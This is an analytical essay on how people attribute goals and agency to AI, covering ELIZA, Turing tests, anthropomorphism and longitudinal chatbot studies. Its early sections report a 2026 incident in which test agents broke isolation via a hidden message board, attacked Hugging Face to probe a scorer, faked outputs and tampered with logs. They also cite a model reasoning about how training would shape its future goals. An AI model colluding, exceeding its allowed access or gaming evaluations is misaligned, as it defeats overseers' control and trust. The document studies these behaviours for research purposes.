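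The premise about two mice is also much weaker when the aim is prediction, because we can put two mice in a grid and count what they do, even though we may be unable to calculate what they should do. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying agents in realistic simulations, and are open to using goal measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal keeps predicting behaviour when circumstances change, while a spurious one predicts it only in the circumstances where someone first proposed it.

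Somebody still has to choose the test situations, and an overseer may do well on one set and badly on another. An agent that recognises a test and behaves differently in it could also make the overseer look better calibrated than she is. These problems limit how far a score generalises, but Marta and Joel are still wrong about the cases they judged.

### What the agents of 2026 did

In July 2026 OpenAI gave a hacking test to tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Greenblatt, who investigated with two METR staff members, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident.

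The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers. The order of events supports this conclusion. If the agents had wanted only the answers, we would expect them to have stopped once their cheat could produce the answer to any task. They continued because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. To predict this, an observer would have needed to know the agents' mistaken belief as well as their goal, which is how Dennett's intentional stance is supposed to work.

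Even here it is hard to say exactly what the goal was. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others, so "pass my own test" doesn't predict their behaviour well. They may have been trying to get the whole group past the scorer, or may have given in to other agents' requests, some of which were very insistent. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, so it would be a mistake to read the tampering with logs as a plot against the staff. The investigation was also limited, because OpenAI set its scope and the volume of material forced the investigators to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

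*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) concerns goals that reach beyond the task at hand. While reading transcripts of standard tests at the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape later models, although the tests mentioned neither training nor future models. For example, it considered that training might reinforce a bad action taken now, and let this influence what it did.

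GLM-5.3 seemed to think that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. An overseer who considers only the current task would struggle to predict a model that acts on such reasoning. But a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its actions and can be hard to interpret. OpenAI researchers found that by the end of reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about how it was being tested could become so elaborate that they had difficulty telling whether it thought it was in training.

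In the spring of 2025, models often failed to take a second measurement of a block, while in the summer of 2026, agents spent days trying to get past a scorer. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but the change would be hard to explain without some rise in actual agency.

### Have researchers made the apes' mistake?

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues think researchers are themselves prone to attributing too much agency to AI. They compare studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such examples without asking how often they would occur by chance.

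The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded and counted everything Nim signed, he discovered that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs. Nim's best-known "sentence" was sixteen signs repeatedly demanding an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in AI research. In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The evidence from the Hugging Face incident is much better, because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could report, for instance, that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked outputs. METR (2026) has also begun rating incidents by how far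 the agent overstepped its bounds and how much it tried to hide, which makes them easier to compare. The GLM-5.3 finding is closer to the "water bird" anecdote, since it started with striking passages that two researchers came across in their reading.

Critics also complain that many studies lack proper control conditions or practically instruct the model to misbehave. If researchers tell a model to give wrong answers and it then underperforms, they have learned mainly that it follows instructions. In the July incident, nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents recognised that doing so was outside their task. But they had been told to pass a hacking test, so the incident shows agents pursuing a given goal by forbidden means. That is enough for agency, but it doesn't show that the agents had formed their own goals.

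The incident also lacks a good comparison group. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board around the start of the attack soon joined in, but the analysis generally covers only agents that used the board. So we can't tell from it why the great majority of agents in the test never used the board.

Summerfield and colleagues also want a clearer theory of what scheming is and what would count as evidence for it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) partly provides this with a formal account of why certain traits become more common during training, but researchers still have to decide which behaviour counts as each trait.

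Their last criticism is of language that implies beliefs and desires. They point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, but informed that another is better, might waver between the two without alarming anybody. Wavering between finishing a task and shutting down is formally similar, yet people readily describe it as resistance. We can judge whether such language is justified by how well it helps us predict behaviour. Saying that the July agents wanted to get past the scorer explains why they carried on once they had the answers, while Greenblatt's remark that agents often expressed great excitement on finding the message board explains much less.

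The essay is an argument about research practice and doesn't measure what researchers believe, so we can't use it to tell whether they overestimate or underestimate how goal-directed AI systems are. Summerfield and colleagues also accept that the comparison with chimpanzees fails in one respect, because AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable. The same sceptical view could be right about the models of early 2025 and wrong about those of late 2026.

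### The shape of A(c)

No study seems to have applied a single measure of agency to systems from the chatbots of 2023 to the agents of 2026, so nobody can plot actual agency against capability. Agency very probably increases with capability on long agentic tasks, since an agent that loses track of its work after an hour can't pursue a goal for a week. METR reports that current agents can complete some tasks that would take humans weeks.

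Goal-directedness need not rise smoothly with capability, because capability only limits how far an agent can pursue a goal. How far it does so also depends on its training and instructions. Most of the activity in the July attack came from an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 behaved deceptively less often than the earlier model o3, and strongly worded goals in the prompt markedly affected its deception. Deception evidently doesn't increase with every new model. It is not the same as goal-directedness, but overseers often treat it as a sign of a hidden goal.

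How much goal-directedness rises as AI systems improve also depends on the measure. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) tends to rise with skill, because a goal predicts a competent system's behaviour better than a clumsy one's. Everitt and colleagues' score controls for skill, and their results give much less reason to expect a steady rise.

For chat, the curve is probably lower and flatter, though the evidence is thin and partly old. Everitt and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which language models did not work towards any outcome over several turns of conversation. A conversation also offers fewer chances to observe a goal. MEG adds up over decisions, so a system that favours its goal 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 on one two-way choice and about 9.6 on fifty of them. Some of the gap between chat and agentic work may therefore reflect what we can observe. For example, a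 model might steer a conversation towards the user's approval without anyone thinking to test for it.

The same model can show very little agency in conversation and a great deal when it has tools and several days to work. If people attribute the same agency to it in both settings, they could be overestimating its agency in chat while already underestimating it on long tasks with tools.

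## Goals read into conversation, from ELIZA to current chatbots

People read purposes into conversational programs even when those programs could do very little. ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, did not choose its replies to serve a goal, so anyone who thought it had goals of its own was over-attributing agency. If attribution simply rose with capability, people should credit today's language models with far more agency than they credited to ELIZA.

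### How ELIZA worked

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that finds a keyword in the user's sentence, splits the sentence with a decomposition rule and builds a reply with a reassembly rule.

1. The program swaps "you" for "I" as it reads, which gives "I are very helpful", and takes "you" as the keyword.
2. It tries the decomposition rules for that keyword in order. One rule needs the words "I remind you of" and fails. The next needs "I are", so it matches and splits off "very helpful".
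3. It takes a reassembly rule attached to the match, "What makes you think I am", and adds the words it split off.

ELIZA then prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time a sentence fits this pattern, the program uses the next reassembly rule in its list, returning to the first only after using them all. These rules apply whatever the split-off words mean, so "You are a wet umbrella" would have produced "What makes you think I am a wet umbrella". A user could still easily hear modesty in the reply about being helpful, or a therapist's wish to turn the conversation back to the patient.

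Other replies seem to show insight. When a sentence contains several keywords, the program uses the one with the highest rank. "Everybody" outranks "I", so "I know everybody laughed at me" can produce "Who in particular are you thinking of". The insight came from Weizenbaum, who ranked the words this way when he wrote the script because people who say "everybody" very often have somebody specific in mind.

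ELIZA can even seem to follow a line of thought. Late in Weizenbaum's sample conversation, after several exchanges about a father, the user types "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that the user's boyfriend made them come there. A human therapist who asked this would be pursuing a theory about the patient. ELIZA found no keyword in "Bullies", so it reused an earlier sentence containing "my" that it had stored.

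### What Weizenbaum reported

Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly act as if he knew nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has "some purpose in so directing the subsequent conversation". Weizenbaum stressed that the human speaker supplies this goal. He also expected speakers to defend the assumption. A puzzling reply may lead them to invent a cleverer explanation and think more highly of their partner, until the explanations become so strained that they give up their image of the partner.

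The paper contains hardly any evidence for this. Weizenbaum wrote only one sentence about users, saying that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He did not say how many subjects there were, what he had told them or how long they talked. The remark also doesn't show that people attribute goals to machines. Someone who believes that a person is typing is right to assume that the typist has goals, and is wrong only about who is typing. To find out what people attribute to a program, we need users who know that it is one. Weizenbaum himself suggested such an experiment, asking what a subject would come to believe about a machine after talking to it.

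*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) cites Weizenbaum's 1966 paper and 1976 book as evidence that users attributed understanding, empathy and involvement to ELIZA, though none of these is quite a goal. This evidence has the same weakness as the story of Washoe's "water bird", because we don't know how many users didn't attribute these qualities to ELIZA. Weizenbaum's reports show that the ELIZA effect can happen, but we can't tell from them how common or strong it was.

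### Why people see minds in machines

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism. People anthropomorphise a thing more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit it, when they want to understand and predict what it will do, and when they lack social connection. They call the second factor effectance motivation. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter by Waytz, describes it as a desire to deal effectively with one's environment by controlling, predicting and understanding it.

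Epley illustrated the idea for Chicago Booth with a car. A driver thinks no more about the car if it starts in the morning, but gives it a mind and gets angry at it if it won't start. In *Making sense by making sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) found that people anthropomorphised products more when the products were unpredictable. In Dennett's terms, the angry driver takes the intentional stance towards a machine that calls for the physical stance.

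Marta did the same when the folder vanished. If it had stayed where it was, she would have had no reason to think about the agent's motives. Her job may also have made the mistake more likely. If the theory is right, overseers could be more prone to over-attribution than casual users, because their work gives them a strong reason to want to predict the system.

The theory gives two opposite predictions about better systems. More reliable systems surprise people less, so people should less often assume a mind to explain what the systems do. More fluent systems resemble people more closely, so knowledge about humans should seem to fit them better. People could attribute minds to systems more or less often as the systems improve, depending on which effect is stronger at a given level of capability.

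Attribution could also fall and then rise as systems improve. In an invented example, attribution is the average of unpredictability and human-likeness. As capability c goes from 0 to 1, unpredictability falls as 1 − c and human-likeness rises as c². Attribution is then 0.5 for the weakest system, 0.375 at c = 0.5, and 0.5 again for the strongest. A researcher who compared only ELIZA with the latest model might conclude that capability makes no difference.

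Language models complicate the prediction because they are only partly predictable. A good model gives the right answer nearly every time, but in different words. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 participants either one answer from GPT-4 or ten answers to the same question. They expected the ten answers to reduce anthropomorphism by making it clearer that a machine had produced the text, but found no significant effect in the ratings.

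In interviews, participants drew opposite conclusions from the variation. One called the varying answers "word salad". Another rated them very lifelike, and a third pointed out that a person asked the same question ten times would also vary the wording. The study had 19 participants, mostly graduate students who were not much inclined to anthropomorphise, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the interviews suggest that unpredictable conversation doesn't affect people the way a car that fails to start does, because people expect other people to vary what they say.

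### ELIZA and language models before the same kind of judge

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, have run three Turing tests that included both ELIZA and language models. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, judges judged ELIZA to be human in 22 per cent of games, GPT-4 with its best prompt in 49.7 per cent, and real people in 66 per cent. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, the figures were 22, 54 and 67 per cent.

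*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* used a harder format. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges who were guessing would pick the program half the time.

| Program | Games won with a plain prompt | Games won with a persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | not tested |
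| ELIZA (takes no prompt) | 23% | – |

The persona prompt told the model to act like an introverted 19-year-old who isn't very knowledgeable about the world, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and never ends a sentence with a full stop. This prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success without any change to the model.

Capability played some part. With the same persona prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate was 17 percentage points higher than LLaMA's, and ELIZA could not have followed the prompt. But the prompt worked partly by making the models hide their abilities.

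The judges' reasons also had little to do with ability. They most often cited linguistic style (27 per cent) and conversational flow (23 per cent), and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. Not knowing something any AI would know was one of the best signs that a witness was human.

Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. They found it sarcastic, or thought an AI would not "be so rude". One judge chose ELIZA with 87 per cent confidence because the real person had been so hostile. ELIZA's 23 per cent therefore partly reflects what people in 2025 expected of AI, and we can't treat it as a measure of how readily people see understanding in a simple program.

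These verdicts are also weak evidence of which goals people attributed, because a judge who decides that a witness is a machine may still think it has a goal. Jones and Bergen had told every language model that its goal was to convince the judge that it was human, and the judges had read the same instruction for witnesses. Someone who correctly identified GPT-4o as a machine could therefore have credited it with that goal or with none, and the results would count either judge as correct. A person who took ELIZA for a human credited it with a goal it lacked, but so does someone who mistakes a recorded announcement for a live one.

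### Warmth, competence and style

The persona prompt changed many things at once, from punctuation to general knowledge. Kadambi and colleagues separated two of the more likely influences, warmth and competence. They had 58 people chat with Gemini 2.0 and used prompts to set each trait independently to a minimal, medium or maximal level. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every second conversation.

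Raising warmth from minimal to maximal made the chatbot seem 1.31 points more human-like, while raising competence had no significant effect. Competence increased trust by 2.31 points, compared with 0.60 for warmth. Most of each change came between the minimal and medium levels, so a moderately warm chatbot seemed nearly as human-like as a very warm one.

Another 57 participants talked to chatbot versions that differed in empathy. Human-likeness ratings rose by up to 0.49 points when the chatbot seemed to share the user's feelings, and by up to 0.37 points when it seemed to understand them.

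This is the clearest evidence that warmth affects anthropomorphism more than competence does, but it is not a test of capability. The incompetent chatbot was the same model instructed to seem less able. A person who finds Gemini equally human-like in both roles might still react differently to a model that can do things Gemini can't. The participants were also young, about 21 on average, and they rated human-likeness rather than goals.

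A much larger experiment, reported in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), also kept the model constant. In it, 1,101 people talked with Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. A prompt made the model either very prone or much less prone to behaviours such as expressing empathy, claiming feelings or referring to a body. People rated the first version 4 and the second 3.25 on a five-point scale of human-likeness. The difference was smaller, but still present, when participants described the chatbot in their own words.

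Ibrahim and colleagues also compared four chatbots from competing companies in simulated conversations. All four had similar profiles, dominated by relationship-building and the use of "I". The researchers suspect this is because the chatbots had similar training after the initial stage. If so, models of different ability may seem about equally human because their developers chose similar manners for them.

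The behaviours were most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching, and less frequent in those about career advice or trip planning. This complicates oversight, because a coding agent probably gives fewer of these cues than a chatbot consoling a lonely user, though it may well be pursuing a goal much more persistently.

### What people hear about AI

People also form their views of a system from what others say about it. Chen and colleagues showed participants videos that followed Dennett's three stances. The machine video explained how language models generate text, the tool video covered what they are good for, and the companion video presented them as social partners with agency and intentions.

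The companion video raised ratings of both cognitive capacities (an average of 5.00, against 4.47 in the other groups) and emotional ones, such as having intentions (2.15, against 1.62), but not of physiological ones, such as feeling tired. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. Neither the machine video nor the tool video brought ratings below those of people who had watched no video. Emotional capacities had little room to fall, since their average was already close to the bottom of the scale.

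In the follow-up, some participants rated the models before answering questions with Theta's help, and others rated them afterwards. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Among participants who had watched the companion video, those who had seen these answers gave lower cognitive ratings (5.41 versus 5.83), as did those in the tool video group (4.79 versus 5.33). Emotional ratings showed no sign of a change. Poor performance seems to have lowered people's opinion of what the models could do without affecting whether they thought the models had intentions, although here too the ratings were already low and had little room to fall.

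Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a subtler influence. They edited published articles about language models or recommendation systems into two versions that differed only in wording. Where one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The 718 American participants each read seven or eight pages of one version and answered questions about AI before and after.

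The wording made little or no measurable difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, so they could find evidence for or against an effect. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. A further 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so the method could detect changes in opinion.

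The two experiments changed different things and asked different questions, which may explain why their results look contradictory. Chen and colleagues' companion video claimed that language models could be partners with intentions, whereas Hou and colleagues changed the phrasing of articles that made no such claim. Hou and colleagues also did not ask whether AI systems have goals. Their closest questions were whether humans might lose control of AI and how much responsibility an AI system bears for harm. On both, the results for language models alone were inconclusive.

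Banning the word "thinks" from incident reports is therefore unlikely to have much effect on its own. The claims the reports make about the agent probably matter more.

### Does the impression fade?

Some philosophers see a sharp break between ELIZA and its successors. Freire and colleagues discuss the argument that the impression of linguistic agency soon disappears when people talk to ELIZA but normally goes unchallenged when they talk to language models. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) connects this argument with the "Whole Hog Thesis" that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, able to know, believe and desire things.

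The way ELIZA works makes the first half of the argument plausible. ELIZA discards nearly everything the user types and cycles through fixed lists, so its phrases must eventually repeat. Weizenbaum wrote that the magic of such a program "crumbles away" once somebody explains it. Yet some of his subjects were hard to convince even when told the truth, which suggests that the impression doesn't disappear quickly.

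Ibrahim and colleagues' simulated conversations with language models give the argument some support. For 9 of the 14 human-like behaviours they tracked, at least half of the first appearances came after the model's first reply. The cues therefore accumulate during a conversation, at least over the five exchanges in each simulation. Freire and colleagues object that a model's accuracy can decline in long conversations, which might end the illusion. They add that even perfect consistency would not show that users are right about the model, since better performance could make the ELIZA effect stronger.

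Chen and colleagues' participants rated the emotional capacities of language models, including intentions, at an average of 1.75 out of 7, which also makes it hard to call the impression unchallenged. One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish what people experience during a conversation from what they say when they reflect on it in a survey. Freire and colleagues compare the experience to seeing a face in a cloud, which we may still see even when we know it's only a cloud. A user could take a chatbot's answer as something it meant to say, and an hour later sincerely deny that the chatbot means anything.

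If that is right, surveys underestimate how much agency people attribute to chatbots while talking to them. But none of the experiments measured how long the impression lasts with either kind of program. Researchers could have people talk to each kind for an hour and ask them every few minutes what, if anything, the program was trying to achieve.

### Manner or capability

Changes in manner and framing shifted how human-like people found the systems, though the systems themselves stayed the same. Kadambi and colleagues' change in warmth shifted ratings by about 22 per cent of the scale's full range, Ibrahim and colleagues' change in behaviour by about 19 per cent, and Chen and colleagues' companion video by about 8 per cent. No comparable experiment kept the manner constant, replaced a weak model with a strong one, and asked people about the model's goals. The closest result is the 17-point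 gap between GPT-4.5 and LLaMA with the same persona, but participants there judged only which witness seemed human.

In conversation, then, how much agency people attribute to a chatbot probably depends more on warmth, style and framing than on capability. Capability matters mostly because a strong model can keep up a manner that a weak one can't. So attribution need not rise with capability from one model to the next. If a developer releases a more capable assistant with a brusquer manner, users may well see less of a mind in it than in its predecessor. If the new model were also more goal-directed, the signed error would shift towards under-attribution, because attributed agency would fall while actual agency rose.

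## How attribution changes with repeated use and over the years

Most experiments on conversation with chatbots last a single session, but an overseer may work with the same agent for months. Experience might correct her first impression of what the agent is trying to do, or it might reinforce it. Researchers have followed chatbot users for five days to five weeks, but they mostly asked about empathy, closeness or consciousness. Only one of the studies below reports how much agency users attributed to the chatbot week by week.

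### Attributed agency over four weeks

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 110 Americans who already used the companion apps Replika or Character.ai. Once a week for four weeks, participants talked to a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which had little instruction beyond acting as a companion, listening and keeping its answers short. They rated their own companions beforehand and the chatbot after each session. The agency scale came from Gray and colleagues, so it covers more than the pursuit of goals.

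| Average rating out of 7 | Own companion | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4.73 | 4.63 | 4.32 | 4.51 | 4.57 |
| Intelligence | 5.78 | 5.55 | 4.75 | 5.07 | 5.30 |
| Experience (feelings and sensations) | 3.38 | 2.71 | 2.67 | 2.76 | 2.66 |

Attributed agency fell in the second week and then mostly recovered. It rose and fell with perceived intelligence, while attributed experience hardly changed, so participants may have been revising their opinion of what the chatbot could do rather than of whether it had aims.

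The high score in the first week is probably due in part to the AI companions people already had. Those who saw more agency in their own companion also saw more in the new chatbot, so they seem to have carried over their earlier judgement and then lowered it as they got to know the new chatbot. An overseer who switches from one coding agent to another could easily do the same.

The recovery is harder to interpret. From the second week on, the chatbot received the text of earlier sessions, so participants were no longer rating quite the same system. The number of participants also fell from 95 in the second week to 84 in the fourth, and Hwang and colleagues noticed that less engaged people were more likely to leave. If the 84 who stayed never changed their ratings, the eleven who left would have had to rate the chatbot's agency at about 2.4 for their departure to produce the whole recovery.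 That rating is low enough that the departures are unlikely to explain all of the recovery, but they could explain some of it.

Hwang and colleagues fitted a parabola to the gap between the two sets of ratings, and expected most such gaps to close within a few more sessions. But the parabola keeps rising after the gap closes, and for agency it would put the chatbot's rating above 9 by the tenth week, on a scale with a maximum of 7. The ratings dipped and partly recovered over the four weeks, which isn't enough to tell where they would settle.

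Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, could have provided a second curve, but their measure barely reflects judgements about planning. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated the chatbot or the games on experience, consciousness, agency and human-likeness. The researchers averaged these ratings into one anthropomorphism score. Only one of its 22 items is about planning, so if everyone's rating of Replika's ability to plan had risen by two points, the score would have risen by about 0.1.

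Guingrich and Graziano report what the score correlated with, but not whether it rose or fell over the three weeks. They first measured it on day 7, so they would also have missed any change in the first few days, when people were learning what Replika was like.

In the same study, people who wanted company on the first day anthropomorphised Replika more over the following weeks (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people did not (0.03). This only partly supports the theory that a lack of social connection makes people anthropomorphise. Participants who already believed that AI has agency also anthropomorphised Replika more. Even the people playing word games attributed some mental states to the games.

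### Empathy, closeness and understanding

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 89 people who spent at least ten minutes a day discussing personal matters with Copilot, Gemini, Pi or ChatGPT, and 60 who used AI as they normally would. Over five weeks, the empathy they perceived in AI rose by 35 per cent in the first group and 9 per cent in the second.

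Agreement that the AI "behaved and talked like a human" rose by 23 per cent among active users and by 8 per cent in the comparison group. The 15-percentage-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −6 to +35. The percentages also make the changes look bigger than they are, because moving from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale counts as a rise of 100 per cent. On the scale itself, active users rated the AI's empathy about half a point higher than the comparison group did.

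Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some used a model with access to their earlier sessions, some used a model given their answers to a long survey, and the rest used a model with no information about them. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a session, or 0.6 points over the five days, and personalisation made no difference to the rise.

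Perceived competence rose by nearly as much, even though the model without any personal information was no more capable on the fifth day than on the first. An overseer can evidently come to think her agent is improving when it hasn't changed, so researchers who want to plot attribution against capability need to measure capability separately instead of asking users about it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, found a decline. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants' sense of connection, which included feeling that the AI understood them and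 was aware of their thoughts and feelings, fell by 1.7 points out of 100 each week, and it fell faster among those with a relationship-seeking version.

The rise that Chandra and colleagues found and the decline that Kirk and colleagues found may both be right, because the two studies started measuring at different times. Chandra and colleagues took their first ratings before the daily conversations began, and Kirk and colleagues took theirs after a week of them. An early rise followed by a slow decline would fit both results, but neither study shows that full pattern in one group of people. Differences between the models or the questions could also explain the results.

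The effect of repetition might also depend on how capable the chatbot is. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier study in which 118 people had seven short conversations with the social chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. The participants grew less attracted to it and told it less about themselves, whereas Akbulut and colleagues' participants felt closer to a much newer model each day. A weak chatbot may run out of things to say. But the two studies also differed in topic, length and participants, so the comparison is at best weak evidence that capability matters.

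### What repetition does to beliefs about AI in general

Kirk and colleagues also asked whether participants saw their chatbot as a tool or a friend. On a 100-point scale, people with a relationship-seeking version rated it about 14 points closer to "friend" than people with a relationship-avoiding version did. On average, both groups still considered it more of a tool. The gap had formed by the end of the first week and changed little afterwards.

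Beliefs about AI in general seem to take longer to change. After a month, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking version of a chatbot rated AI 11 points higher on seeming conscious and 5 points higher on really being conscious. Among 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the version they talked to made no clear difference to their ratings of whether AI really is conscious (0.9 points). A month of friendly conversation with one chatbot could therefore affect how someone judges the next AI system they use.

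People most often saw the moderately relationship-seeking version as a friend, and saw the most intense version that way less often. The effect therefore rose and then fell with the model's warmth, but this pattern describes differences in the model's manner, not in its capability or the time people spent with it.

None of these studies can replace a study of the goals people attribute to chatbots, because someone can feel close to a chatbot without thinking it wants anything.

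*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists further weaknesses of controlled studies that run for weeks. The researchers decide when people talk to the chatbot, some participants drop out, and people who know they are being recorded may behave differently. The volunteers also don't represent users in general. The schedule and the recording matter less in studies of oversight than in studies of companionship, because overseers also work to a schedule and know that their employer keeps logs.

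The choice of people and tasks matters more. A volunteer chatting about her friendships rarely discovers that she has misread the chatbot's purpose, and the mistake has few consequences. Marta can find out that a mistyped path emptied her folder. If someone shows her the path, she may check the scripts first the next time a folder goes missing. Otherwise she will remember the incident as sabotage, and a year of similar incidents could make her more suspicious without improving her accuracy. None of the long studies gave participants this kind of feedback about a system's goals, so we don't know how much it would help.

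### Do heavy users see more of a mind?

In 2024 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported that people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. The correlation doesn't show whether use makes people see a mind in ChatGPT, whether people who see a mind in it enjoy talking to it and so use it more, or whether something else causes both.

A wish for company could lead people both to use chatbots more and to attribute more mind to them. In an invented example, 100 people who want company rate a chatbot's mind at 4, and 100 people who don't want company rate it at 2. If 80 of the first group and 20 of the second are heavy users, heavy users give an average rating of 3.6 and light users 2.4, even though using the chatbot has changed nobody's rating. Guingrich and Graziano found that a wish for company is associated with anthropomorphism. Kirk and colleagues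 found that heavy AI users were eleven times more likely than others to have turned to AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year.

Researchers can settle the direction with an experiment that controls who uses the system and how much. Chandra and colleagues came closest to doing this. Their active users came to see more empathy in the AI than the comparison group did, but the result for human-likeness was inconclusive, and the researchers did not ask about agency. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of the model, so we know that a month with a friendlier version made people more willing to believe in AI consciousness. They did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one, so they can't be as confident about the effect of the amount of use.

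Use and attribution may influence each other. People who had spent the month with a relationship-seeking version were more inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards, by about 6 points out of 100. If further companionship then strengthens their belief in AI minds, the beliefs of heavy and light users will diverge, and a single survey will measure only the gap between them at that time.

### Researchers and the public

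If contact alone led people to attribute minds to AI, AI researchers should do so the most, since they presumably spend more time with AI than almost anyone. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The questions were about the capacity to feel and perceive, which is experience rather than agency.

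| Median probability that AI with subjective experience exists | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The researchers gave a slightly lower figure for the present than the public did, and were less inclined to think that it would never happen. Across all dates, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' forecasts. Researchers also know much more than the public about how the systems work, so the comparison can't separate the effects of contact and knowledge.

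The researchers disagreed more than the medians show. Half of those who gave a probability for 2024 put it at 1 per cent or less, but the average was 12 per cent because a minority gave much higher figures. A company that recruits AI researchers as overseers shouldn't assume they all start with the same view.

The two groups disagreed more clearly about which tasks require subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. Most researchers did not think any task on the list required it. This difference could affect how the public reacts to better systems. Someone who believes that only a feeling being can write a complex book, and then reads a good one by an AI, has to credit the AI with feelings or give up the belief. Attribution might therefore rise sharply for some people and stay the same for others.

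Most of the public (59 per cent) and just under half of the researchers also agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it. This belief is risky for an overseer, because someone who associates danger mainly with subjective experience may become less vigilant after deciding that an agent has none.

### What could lie behind a trend

A single survey can't show a trend, but some researchers have repeated their questions. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked Americans about AI minds in its 2021 and 2023 AIMS surveys, and the later respondents attributed more mind to AI. Cheng and colleagues (2025) spent about a year collecting Americans' metaphors for AI, which became warmer and more human-like over that time. Both results come from a period when the public mostly knew AI as a chatbot, before the long-running agents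 of 2026.

At least four things could cause such a rise: better models, more time spent with them, different news coverage and a change in who the users are. A change in users can raise the average rating even if nobody changes their mind. If early users of a chatbot rate its mind at 2.5 and people who start later rate it at 3.5, a survey of users will average 2.5 in the first year and 3.0 once the late starters make up half of them. A survey of the whole population avoids this problem because it includes the late starters from the beginning.

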